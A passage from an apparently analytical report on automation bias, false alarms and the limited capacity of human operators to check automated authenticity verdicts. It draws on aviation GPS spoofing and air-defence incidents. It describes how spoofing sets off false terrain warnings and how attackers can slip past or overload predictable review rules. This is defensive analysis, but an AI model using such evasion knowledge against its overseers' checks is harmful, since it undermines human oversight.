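According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's research group found that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when contrary information was easy to see. When people had to look for that information, attention and effort mattered more. This suggests that putting the camera image next to the verdict would mostly help against weak bias. An officer who believes the software is superior could still disregard the image.

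Better automation can make the bias worse. Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. It is partly sensible to check less when a system is nearly always right, because checking is then usually a waste of time, but whether this leaves the officer worse off depends on the enemy.

Suppose an enemy sends 100 false tracks (all figures here are invented). A mediocre detector passes 10 of them, and the officer, who has learned to be careful, notices 60% of those, so 4 get through. An excellent detector passes only 1, but the officer has become less careful and notices just 20% of what it misses. On average, 0.8 get through, so the excellent detector is still much better. But if the enemy finds a kind of fake that both detectors always pass, 40 of 100 get through with the mediocre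 detector and 80 with the excellent one. The extra errors officers make because a detector has a good record therefore matter most when an adversary can choose when it fails.

### Early experiments in simulators

Much of the early research was about pilots. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire and gave pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made this mistake.

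In their simulator experiments, Skitka and colleagues told participants that the automated aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the other instruments were completely reliable. This design gave participants who checked the instruments no good reason to trust the aid when the two disagreed. Participants still made both omission and commission errors.

This makes the experiments good evidence that automation bias exists, but it also makes the participants' task easier than the officer's. No instrument in the command post is completely reliable. If the software accepts a track as authentic and the camera shows empty sky, the camera may be pointing the wrong way. Operators in the field have to decide which source to believe, so some of what looks like bias there could be a reasonable guess.

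### Judging faces with worthless advice

In a more recent experiment on authenticity itself, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs of real people and half synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which some participants were told was made by an AI and others were told was made by humans. The researchers had made up the predictions, and exactly half were correct, so following them was no better than guessing.

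Participants classified about 66% of the faces correctly, compared with 67% for people in earlier research who had no advice. On average, they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues interpret this as strategic use of the advice, meaning that people relied on it more when it was useful.

The comparison with unaided accuracy suggests instead that the advice swayed people by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm cancelled out. Someone who ignored the advice and judged the faces with 67% accuracy would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the incorrect ones. People actually agreed with about 4 more of each.

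The answers to a question about how much people had used the advice point the same way:

| Reported use of the advice | Agreed with correct advice (of 40) | Agreed with wrong advice (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Never | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

People who said they always used the advice agreed with it no more often than others when it was right, but considerably more often when it was wrong. Using the advice may not have caused their mistakes, because people who are bad at recognising synthetic faces may also be more inclined to seek help.

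Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or from humans made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the AI label in Klingbeil's game. The perceived authority of AI may depend on the task. But people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when the advice supposedly came from an AI, though not when it supposedly came from humans.

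Like the officer, these participants saw a verdict before deciding whether something was genuine. They also leaned towards answering "real", which would be a dangerous habit for an operator. But the situations differ a lot. The participants were members of the public whose pay did not depend on their answers, and they could see the whole face, whereas the officer can't see the pulses behind a track. A detector in service should also be far more accurate than chance, so ignoring it would usually be a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that people struggle to filter out bad advice than of how often a trained operator would trust a detector that wrongly passed fake data.

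### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested people closer to the officer's profession. In 2025, they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. After each answer, an AI or a human analyst usually offered a recommendation, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

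The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. The percentages are low partly because the AI was right in about half the trials. The researchers' statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians would follow the AI when it was wrong.

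The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. An officer should respond like the cadets, because a verdict from a well-tested detector deserves more trust.

However, it is unclear whether military training explains the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' "bias" may have been justified deference. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't show training caused it. The two groups were also sampled three years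 apart, and the public had more exposure to AI by the later date.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The number of trials analysed roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right. If the analysis included those rounds, it counted people who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice.

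This experiment is probably the most similar of those here to the officer's situation, because it had a military setting and time limits. But it could measure only commission errors, because participants never had to notice a problem that the AI had missed. An officer whose screen shows no warning could do much worse than the cadets did.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can track aircraft and missiles, classify them and fire without a human command. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare them because the two services used similar technology in very different ways.

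During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three crew members died. The Army's 2002 guidance had made automatic engagement the default, partly because crews have little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. According to the CSET researchers, these factors taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question.

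In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved engaging a wrongly identified track. The requirement for human approval did not prevent these engagements. One researcher concluded that with an inadequately trained crew, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

It is less clear which kind of automation bias the crews showed. A crew that never looked for contrary evidence would have shown weak bias. But Jovchevski and colleagues say the operators noticed that some displays were incorrect and complied anyway, which would be strong bias. Better displays might help a crew that isn't looking for contrary evidence, but a crew that distrusts its displays and fires anyway needs permission, and probably practice, to hold fire. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine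 failures, including Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software.

The Navy gave people a larger role in Aegis. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it automatically. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty.

This did not prevent disasters either. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe this as rejecting the machine's output. The CSET account suggests that the crew never absorbed that output, which seems a more cautious reading. The 1991 manual is also weak evidence about the culture on the Vincennes, because it appeared three years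 after the shootdown.

On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, another Aegis ship made a similar mistake. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew took the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The ship narrowly missed a second jet and, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), targeted a third without firing. The Navy's investigation, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the equipment that should have identified the jets as friendly was not working and that the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link with other units was also unreliable, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

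The faulty equipment is especially relevant to authenticity checks. If sailors believe a system for recognising friends is working, the lack of a signal from it looks like evidence of an enemy. A detector that fails without warning could mislead the air-defence officer in the same way, which is another reason to display "could not check" as a separate result.

The investigators blamed people as well as the machines. They concluded that the decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. Before the incident, the ship had spent only 7 of 45 days operating with the rest of its group.

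These cases show that putting more people in charge of identification is not enough if those people are overloaded or misinformed. They don't show which service's approach is safer, because there are only a few of them, nobody has compared them with the number of correct decisions, and the two systems often face different threats.

### Countermeasures

Asking operators to decide before they see the software's verdict is appealing because it gives them their own opinion to compare with it. It would also give the officer the separate judgement needed if both the operator and the software must pass the track before firing. This need not take long, since the cadets had at most 10 seconds.

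However, Rosbach's pathologists, Klingbeil's players and the cadets all formed an opinion first, and some of them still abandoned it for bad advice. None of these experiments compared them with people who saw the advice from the start, so the results don't show how much deciding first helps. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted people's tendency to stick with the first suggestion they see. It seems worth trying to have the officer quickly note "probably real" or "doubtful" before the verdict appears, as long as this doesn't delay an alert to the crews.

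There is indirect but fairly strong evidence for making contrary information easier to see, since people are less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes more effort. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend displaying the verdict alongside information that could undermine it, such as a second radar that shows nothing. They admit that too much of this information could overwhelm operators or become a formality they click through. They also cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. An authenticity detector should therefore not tell the officer to fire.

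A 2023 study by Vered and colleagues found that explaining how software reached its verdict did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more of them. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling participants why an automated aid might go wrong made them trust it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Perhaps people worry less about a known weakness once they know the reason for it.

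Explanations seem to help mainly when they make checking easier, for example by pointing to a particular camera. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Jovchevski and colleagues also favour "reflection machines", software that asks the operator what a verdict might have overlooked before the operator acts on it. This questioning would take too long with an aircraft four minutes away, as they partly concede, and there is little evidence yet that it reduces errors. It may be more useful before a shift, when officers could discuss which kinds of fake the detector is likely to miss.

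Training probably helps against automation bias, but experience alone doesn't reliably prevent it. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the least experienced seemed more likely to follow them. Patriot missile crews trained a lot, but much of their training apparently taught them to react quickly. Exercises with planted fakes could keep operators from becoming complacent about a detector that is nearly always right, and some researchers recommend "reliance drills" to find out who relies on an AI too much.

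Accountability can reduce both kinds of error, depending on what people are accountable for. In Skitka's experiments, participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance than when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task or not at all. An officer whose superiors mostly measure response times might therefore check less.

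Organisations can also make over-reliance safer for a person's career. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many doubted that software for predicting reoffending was reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. This can have the same effect on decisions as automation bias, though it differs from automation bias because they didn't trust the software. If the officer has to write a report after overruling a verdict but not after following one, the rules encourage reliance. Requiring a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance.

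## False alarms and under-reliance

Under-reliance means ignoring or switching off a system whose verdicts would have improved the decision. For example, the software might wrongly reject so many tracks that the air-defence officer ignores it and fires at a track it has correctly marked "not authentic".

One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use software's advice even when it is better than the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Suppose the officer's software is wrong about 5% of tracks and the camera operator about 10%. An officer who stops using the software after one error, but keeps relying on the camera operator after two, is showing algorithm aversion. Operators can also under-rely on a system they think well of, for example by switching it off because its noise makes it hard to concentrate.

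A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not exist, whatever its cause. Repeated false alarms can make people less likely to respond to true ones, because they learn that nothing usually happens after an alarm. Responding also takes time and attention, so ignoring an alarm saves both immediately and does harm only on the rare occasion when the alarm is true.

This learning is sensible as long as conditions stay the same. In the earlier example of a million tracks, only 9% of the tracks that the software rejected were false. After months of following up rejections and finding ordinary aircraft, an officer would stop paying attention to them. But among threatening tracks, where 1 in 5 was false, 96% of rejections were correct. An officer who had learned from routine traffic to ignore rejections would also ignore them during an attack, when they are nearly always correct.

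Aviation is a good place to study this, because some airline crews now meet false satellite positions in their daily work.

### How a false position sets off a terrain warning

Airliners carry a system that warns the crew if they are about to fly into the ground. Older versions measure height above the ground with a radio altimeter, which times the echo of a radio signal. Newer ones also look up the aircraft's GPS position on a stored terrain map, so they can warn about a mountain still some distance ahead.

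According to IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a briefing from the international pilots' federation, this look-ahead function uses the raw position from the satellite receiver. Spoofing can therefore cause a false warning in four steps:

1. A false signal overpowers the real ones, and the receiver calculates a wrong position.
2. The terrain warning system looks up the wrong position on its map.
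3. It compares the aircraft's altitude with the height of the ground ahead of that position.
4. If the ground there is too high, a recorded voice tells the crew to pull up.

Suppose an aircraft is descending over the sea at 2,500 metres, and a spoofed signal places it 100 kilometres inland among 3,000-metre mountains. The crew will hear a terrain warning even though every component is working as designed. If the spoofed signal instead places an aircraft over a plain when it is among mountains, the crew may hear no warning.

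Boeing (2026) notes in a presentation on GPS interference that spoofing can also falsify altitude. This probably helps explain why crews get terrain warnings at cruising height, which is above every mountain on Earth.

*GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* recommends that pilots stop their navigation computer from using GPS before entering an area where spoofing is likely. It adds that this does not protect other systems, including terrain warning. A crew can therefore recognise the spoofing, navigate correctly without GPS, and still hear a false terrain warning.

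The effects can outlast the interference because the equipment may recover slowly. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, analysed about 370,000 flights and found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 450 kilometres in 30 minutes.

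Some equipment also keeps false data after the real signal returns. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) says terrain warning does not work correctly after spoofing, even when GPS is available again. It also describes receivers that seem normal to the crew but still contain false data. IFALPA says problems may appear on the aircraft's next flight, when a new crew could hear a false warning far from any interference. It therefore asks pilots to record suspected interference in the aircraft's technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

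IFALPA also advises crews to discuss the possibility of false or missing terrain warnings before departure, to use other means of navigation as much as they can, and to avoid plans that depend on a satellite-guided landing. IATA recommends checking the aircraft's position against ground beacons, inertial sensors and air traffic control. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* suggests switching off the look-ahead function at cruising height if the airline's procedures allow it. This seems sensible, but the crew must remember to switch it back on before descending.

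### The number of affected flights

*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt's article for CNN, reports an estimate that GPS interference was affecting around 900 flights a day in April 2026. The estimate is from Benoit Figuet, a researcher whose company tracks the interference. IATA (2026) counted 38.7 million airline flights in 2025, or about 106,000 a day, so the interference affects slightly less than 1% of flights. But it is concentrated around the Middle East, the Black Sea and the Baltic. A Finnair captain told Hunt that most of the airline's southbound flights from Helsinki encounter it, while the president of IFALPA, who mainly flies over the Pacific, had never experienced it.

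It is hard to tell whether the problem is still growing. OPSGROUP estimated that 1,500 flights a day were spoofed in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. That suggests a fall since then, but the two estimates may define an affected flight differently. By contrast, IATA's figures show that airlines reported 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, although crews may also have become better at recognising and reporting them.

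Automatic recordings avoid that problem. In IATA's data, aircraft lost the GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Overall interference may therefore have levelled off at a high rate. These data are weaker evidence about spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can have a strong signal while its position is wrong.

Many people in aviation worry about how this affects pilots. OPSGROUP calls the number of false terrain warnings "astounding" and describes a growing "normalization of risk". One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to switch the terrain alarm off to silence it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide to interference, as quoted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. Hunt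 also quotes the FAA's warning that "once trust in these systems is lost, it can be difficult to regain."

### Thirty airline pilots in a simulator

These worries come from experienced people, but they are not measurements. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) observed how pilots respond to attacks on their instruments. At the University of Oxford, 30 Airbus A320 pilots each flew a simulator through three attacks. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

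| System attacked | First response | Later response | Pilots with at least some distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 aborted the landing and 10 landed | 12 switched the system off | 29 |
| Collision avoidance | 29 followed the system's instructions | 15 turned off the instructions and 11 the whole system | 29 |
| Landing guidance | 26 aborted the landing and 4 landed | 8 kept using part of the system and 18 used another method | 23 |

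The terrain attack targeted the altimeter, not GPS. It simulated false radio pulses that would make the altimeter show the ground approaching too fast, and set off the alarm about 150 metres above the ground. Most pilots aborted the landing automatically, as their training requires. Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five of those said they could disregard it because the weather was good.

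On the second approach, 11 of the remaining 20 pilots switched the system off and 8 landed with the alarm sounding. The last pilot aborted again and then switched it off too. One passage of the paper gives 18 as the number of pilots who switched the system off, but this appears to be a mistake, since 18 pilots landed with it on. None of the 12 who switched it off said they would trust it later in the flight.

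The attack on the collision avoidance system was more disruptive. The system detects nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, instructs the pilot to climb or descend within seconds. The researchers sent up to ten false aircraft towards each pilot. The pilots followed an average of 4.5 instructions before turning the system down, and two flew back to the airport they had come from. One pilot described the effect as "crying wolf".

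Most of the pilots recognised that the other aircraft were false. Some said they normally receive an instruction to manoeuvre once a year at most, and others noticed that the aircraft moved strangely or that air traffic control could not see them. But pilots must obey the instructions while the system is fully on, so recognising a false one did not help much. Three pilots left the system fully on because they thought turning it down was riskier than making unnecessary manoeuvres.

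It's doubtful whether turning the system down was under-reliance, since every alarm in the experiment was false and the pilots lost nothing by it. Testing whether false alarms make pilots miss real danger would have required a genuine warning after the false ones. The experiment does show how quickly professionals will disable an important safety system that keeps raising false alarms, even when they are trained to trust it.

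The setting may have affected this. The 30 pilots flew on desktop computers without the second pilot who would normally share the work, and 26 felt at least somewhat limited by the equipment. They also all faced the attacks in the same order, so distrust from one flight may have carried over to the next. However, after each attack, at least 27 said they would do the same in a real aircraft.

### Noticing a problem without knowing its cause

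There was no alarm in the attack on landing guidance. A false radio beam led the pilots towards a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, so they were roughly 107 metres too high. As they came out of the clouds, lights beside the runway showed that their height was wrong. The 26 pilots who aborted the landing did so at an average height of about 280 metres, with little more than a minute left before touchdown.

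All 26 had noticed that something was wrong, but they disagreed about what it was. Eight concluded that only the vertical guidance was false and kept using the horizontal guidance from the same system. Eleven could not identify the fault and abandoned the whole system. Nine of those eleven chose a GPS-based approach, which would have been a bad choice if the attacker had also been spoofing GPS.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap among 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna. In the first of three flights, false distances and headings drew the student towards the wrong airport. In the second, an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading towards a parallel runway. In the third, shortly after take-off, the displayed speed fell to zero.

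Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond, intermediate students 47 and advanced students 42. The published statistical test does not show that experience made students faster. Its result (*F* = 221.90) is exactly what one gets by comparing the labels for the three experience levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times. The labels and times would differ however the students had behaved. With only seven beginners and nine advanced students, the ten-second difference between those groups could be due to chance.

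All the students, whatever their experience, seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues treat this as a misdiagnosis and attribute it to a lack of awareness of spoofing. That seems a little harsh for the two flights with a false airspeed. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, which GPS spoofing does not affect, so a student who saw the reading fall to zero had good reason to suspect a broken instrument.

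One analyst also noted whether each student showed signs of cognitive biases, such as looking only for evidence that confirmed their first guess. Nobody had validated these measures, and Durieux and colleagues say the measures do not establish that any bias was present. The experiment also left out alarms and air traffic control, which would probably have helped the students in a real flight. However, the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so the students had one correct display that real spoofing might have corrupted.

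A warning might help with this. In an earlier simulator study, Gontar and colleagues (2018) staged attacks on ground-based navigation aids. According to Smith and colleagues, the attacks made pilots less able to monitor their aircraft, and warnings could reduce this effect. An authenticity verdict is one such warning, and it would probably help most if it named the suspect instrument, because the pilots in the Oxford study were fairly good at noticing problems but much worse at finding the cause. For example, the message "Vertical guidance not authentic" would have given the eleven pilots who gave up on the landing system the information they needed.

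Pilots can often act safely without knowing which instrument is wrong. If two instruments disagree during a landing, the crew can usually climb away and try again. The air-defence officer has no equally safe option. If the radar shows an aircraft and the camera shows empty sky, holding fire is right if the radar is wrong but could be disastrous if the camera is wrong. The officer therefore needs to know which sensor is right, and that takes longer than noticing that they disagree.

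### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

The earlier rule for acting on data that may be false also applies to warnings. Ignoring a warning is better only when the probability that it is genuine is below *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the loss from obeying a false warning and *L* is the loss from ignoring a genuine one.

For a terrain warning during a landing, *C* is usually small. Smith and colleagues estimate that the extra fuel for aborting a landing and making a second approach costs a Boeing 737 operator about $216. Suppose the full cost, including the delay, is $10,000, and count the loss of the aircraft and everyone on board as only $100 million. The crew should then obey the warning unless the chance that it is genuine is below about 1 in 10,000.

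A history of false alarms almost never justifies that much confidence. Even if 99 of the last 100 terrain warnings were false, a 1% chance of hitting the ground is a hundred times too high. The pilots who landed because they could see the runway had a much better reason, since their view of the ground did not depend on the warning system. Even so, three pilots in the study said they would have aborted in a real aircraft.

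At cruising height, a crew can reasonably ignore a terrain warning if they can confirm from the air-pressure altimeter that they are at 11,000 metres, because the warning must then be false. Obeying it is also more dangerous there than at low altitude. IFALPA warns that sudden manoeuvres at high altitude can exceed the aircraft's safe limits or bring it close to other traffic.

Nearby interference is not a good enough reason to dismiss a terrain warning. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's guide includes false terrain warnings among the signs of interference. This helps crews recognise spoofing, but a crew could reason in a circle by treating the warning as a sign of spoofing and then taking that spoofing as proof that the warning is false.

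Interference also makes real danger more likely, because a crew that doesn't know its position may be heading for a mountain. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into mountainous terrain in New Mexico on a very dark night, killing all four people on board. The crew had reported losing GPS shortly after take-off, according to UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026). The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says that the US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time, which may have contributed to the loss of navigation. The crash shows why a crew should take a terrain warning seriously when GPS is unreliable, although it involved jamming rather than a false position.

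Bad weather can remove the evidence a crew would need to dismiss a warning. In December 2024, the pilots of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings in fog near Grozny, Russia, and gave up after two attempts to land. The aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin has said that Russian air-defence missiles exploded near it. Figuet told Hunt that interference was not the main cause but had stopped the crew from landing where they were supposed to.

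Switching a system off needs a stronger justification than ignoring one warning, because it also silences later warnings that may be genuine. If an alarm makes it impossible to work, the operator should use the mildest setting that solves the problem, and only for as long as necessary. Half of the Oxford pilots did something like this with collision avoidance, turning off the compulsory instructions but keeping the alerts about nearby aircraft. The air-defence officer's software could similarly hide rejected tracks that pose no threat, while still showing every rejection of a track that looks like an attack.

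An enemy might also cause false alarms on purpose, so that operators switch off a detector before the real attack. Air defences are a more obvious target for this than civilian aircraft. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft with spoofing, and Hunt reports that the usual targets are drones and missiles. If the officer's software suddenly starts rejecting many genuine tracks, the officer should consider that someone may want it switched off.

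## Limited capacity to check

An operator who neither trusts the software too much nor ignores it may still be unable to test its verdict. Checking capacity is the time, access, evidence and skill people have to test a verdict without the software. Requiring a person to approve every action does not provide any of these.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the power to act on that view in the time available. The committee was writing about automated decisions in general, but military approvals are a harder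 case of the same problem.

### Time, access, evidence and skill

The air-defence officer has time for a quick look at other evidence when one aircraft is four minutes away, but not when there are 20 tracks to approve in a minute. The officer then has three seconds for each track, which is only enough time to read the word "authentic" and press a button.

Time helps little if the officer can see only a symbol and a verdict. To test the verdict directly, someone has to see the raw data, which for a radar are the echoes recorded before software turned them into detections. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by a technology executive, describes a similar problem in business, where a manager approves a decision after software has filtered the evidence and ranked the options.

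Raw data are not enough for operators to check authenticity if an attacker controls the data. At the plant that Stuxnet attacked, the readings on the operators' displays came through controllers that the attackers had altered, so studying the displays for longer would not have helped. The operators needed evidence from outside that system, such as the sound of the centrifuges.

An officer who has never learned what a retransmitted pulse looks like will probably not recognise one, even with an hour to check, the recorded echoes and a working camera.

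The chance that an operator catches a wrong pass is roughly a product:

chance of catching it = *x* × *e* × *k*

Here *x* is the chance that the operator examines the data in time, *e* is the chance that the available data and other evidence would expose the fake, and *k* is the chance that the operator recognises what they show. If all three are 90%, the operator catches 73% of wrong passes. If any one of them drops to 10%, the operator catches only 8%, and if it drops to zero, the operator catches none and the approval is a formality. Raw data and outside evidence can partly replace each other, since a picture of empty sky may expose a false track without anyone looking at the echoes, but nothing in the formula makes up for a lack of time or skill.

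### Forty verdicts an hour

Suppose software in a power grid's control room issues 40 verdicts an hour on whether substation readings are authentic, and a controller needs five minutes to check one by phoning the site and comparing meters. A controller who does nothing else can check 12 an hour, or 30%. Checking all 40 would take 200 minutes, so the control room would need four people to keep up.

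Even four people would often be late, because verdicts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes a fixed time *T*, the average wait before one controller can start a check is

average wait = *ρT* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of time that the controller is busy. At 10 verdicts an hour, the controller is busy 83% of the time and could in principle check everything, but the average verdict waits 12.5 minutes. To keep the average wait to a minute, the controller could take only about three verdicts an hour and would be idle some 70% of the time. Managers may see that idle time as waste, but it is what makes a quick check possible.

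### Choosing which verdicts to examine

If the controller can examine only 12 of the 40 verdicts, picking them at random gives every false reading a 30% chance of being examined. It is usually better to pick verdicts where a mistake would do the most harm and the detector's score was close to the threshold, because a further check is most useful where it could change an important decision.

An attacker who learns this rule can avoid it by designing readings that do not look doubtful, or by splitting one large false change into several that are each too small to attract attention. The table compares three rules, assuming that the 12 most doubtful verdicts include 80% of ordinary false readings and the 8 most doubtful include 70%.

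| What the controller examines | Chance of examining an ordinary false reading | Chance of examining one designed to avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 at random | 30% | 30% |
| The 12 most doubtful | 80% | 0% |
| The 8 most doubtful and 4 of the others at random | 74% | 12.5% |

The mixed rule seems best. It is only slightly worse at catching ordinary false readings, and an attacker can no longer be certain of escaping examination. An attacker who needs only one false reading to pass will still escape seven times out of eight, but random checks are much better at stopping attacks that need many. If an attack needs ten, the chance that the controller examines none of them is 26% under the mixed rule and 3% under fully random selection.

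An attacker can also exploit a predictable rule to use up the controller's time. Under the second rule, an attacker who sent a dozen doubtful but harmless readings every hour would take up all the checks. Reserving some checks for random selection limits the damage.

Random checks may also deter attackers. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if nobody examines a false reading, and *P* what they lose if someone catches it. If every examination exposes the fake, attacking is a losing bet when *xP* > (1 − *x*)*G*, which rearranges to

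*x* > *G* / (*G* + *P*)

If an attacker would lose three times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, examining a quarter of the readings is enough to deter them. The controller should therefore examine a larger share of high-stakes verdicts, where the attacker's gain, *G*, is larger, but keep some chance of examining each of the others. This reasoning fits a dishonest employee better than an enemy state, which may lose almost nothing when someone detects a fake.

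### Rare targets and loss of vigilance

So far, the example assumes that a controller who examines a false reading will notice that it is false. People are worse at this when false readings are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

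One reason is that people who almost never find anything stop looking sooner. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the volunteers could still tell a target from the background as well as before but had become less willing to report one. Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because a suspicious shape is more likely to be innocent when targets are rare, but it is still dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

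People also get worse the longer they watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance then stayed roughly level. Rotating operators every half hour might therefore prevent much of this decline.

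A good detector makes the remaining fakes harder for the operator to spot because it leaves so few. In the earlier example of a million tracks, only about 1 in 20,000 passed tracks was false. Someone who examined 12 passed tracks an hour, working full-time, would see a false one about once a year. These fakes are 200 times rarer than the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition, so a miss rate above 30% would not be surprising. Even with a 30% miss rate, a controller who examines 30% of the verdicts would catch only 21% of the wrong passes.

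### How a better checker can weaken its human backup

People can also lose skills they seldom need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an organisation could rationally let this happen after buying a better automated checker.

In their model, evidence about a possible error comes from three sources that add up. Anyone can see a little without special training, which counts as 0.25. Human skill adds *K*, and the automated checker adds *G* while it works. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the share of errors that the organisation detects is

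detection = Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

The function Φ, from the normal distribution, converts a number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Subtracting 1.645 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

Suppose training raises skill (*K*) from 1 to 2. With the weakest checker in the illustration (*G* = 2.25), detection rises from 59% to 68%. With the strongest (*G* = 16), it rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%, because the checker already catches almost everything. But if the checker has failed and *G* is zero, the same training raises detection from 30% to 44%. A better checker therefore makes skill nearly worthless while the checker is working, but no less useful when it fails.

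The organisation then decides how much to spend on skill. It loses 15% of its skill each period unless it pays for practice or training, and it tries to minimise the combined cost of this upkeep and missed errors. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time on average. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
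|---|---|---|---|---|---|
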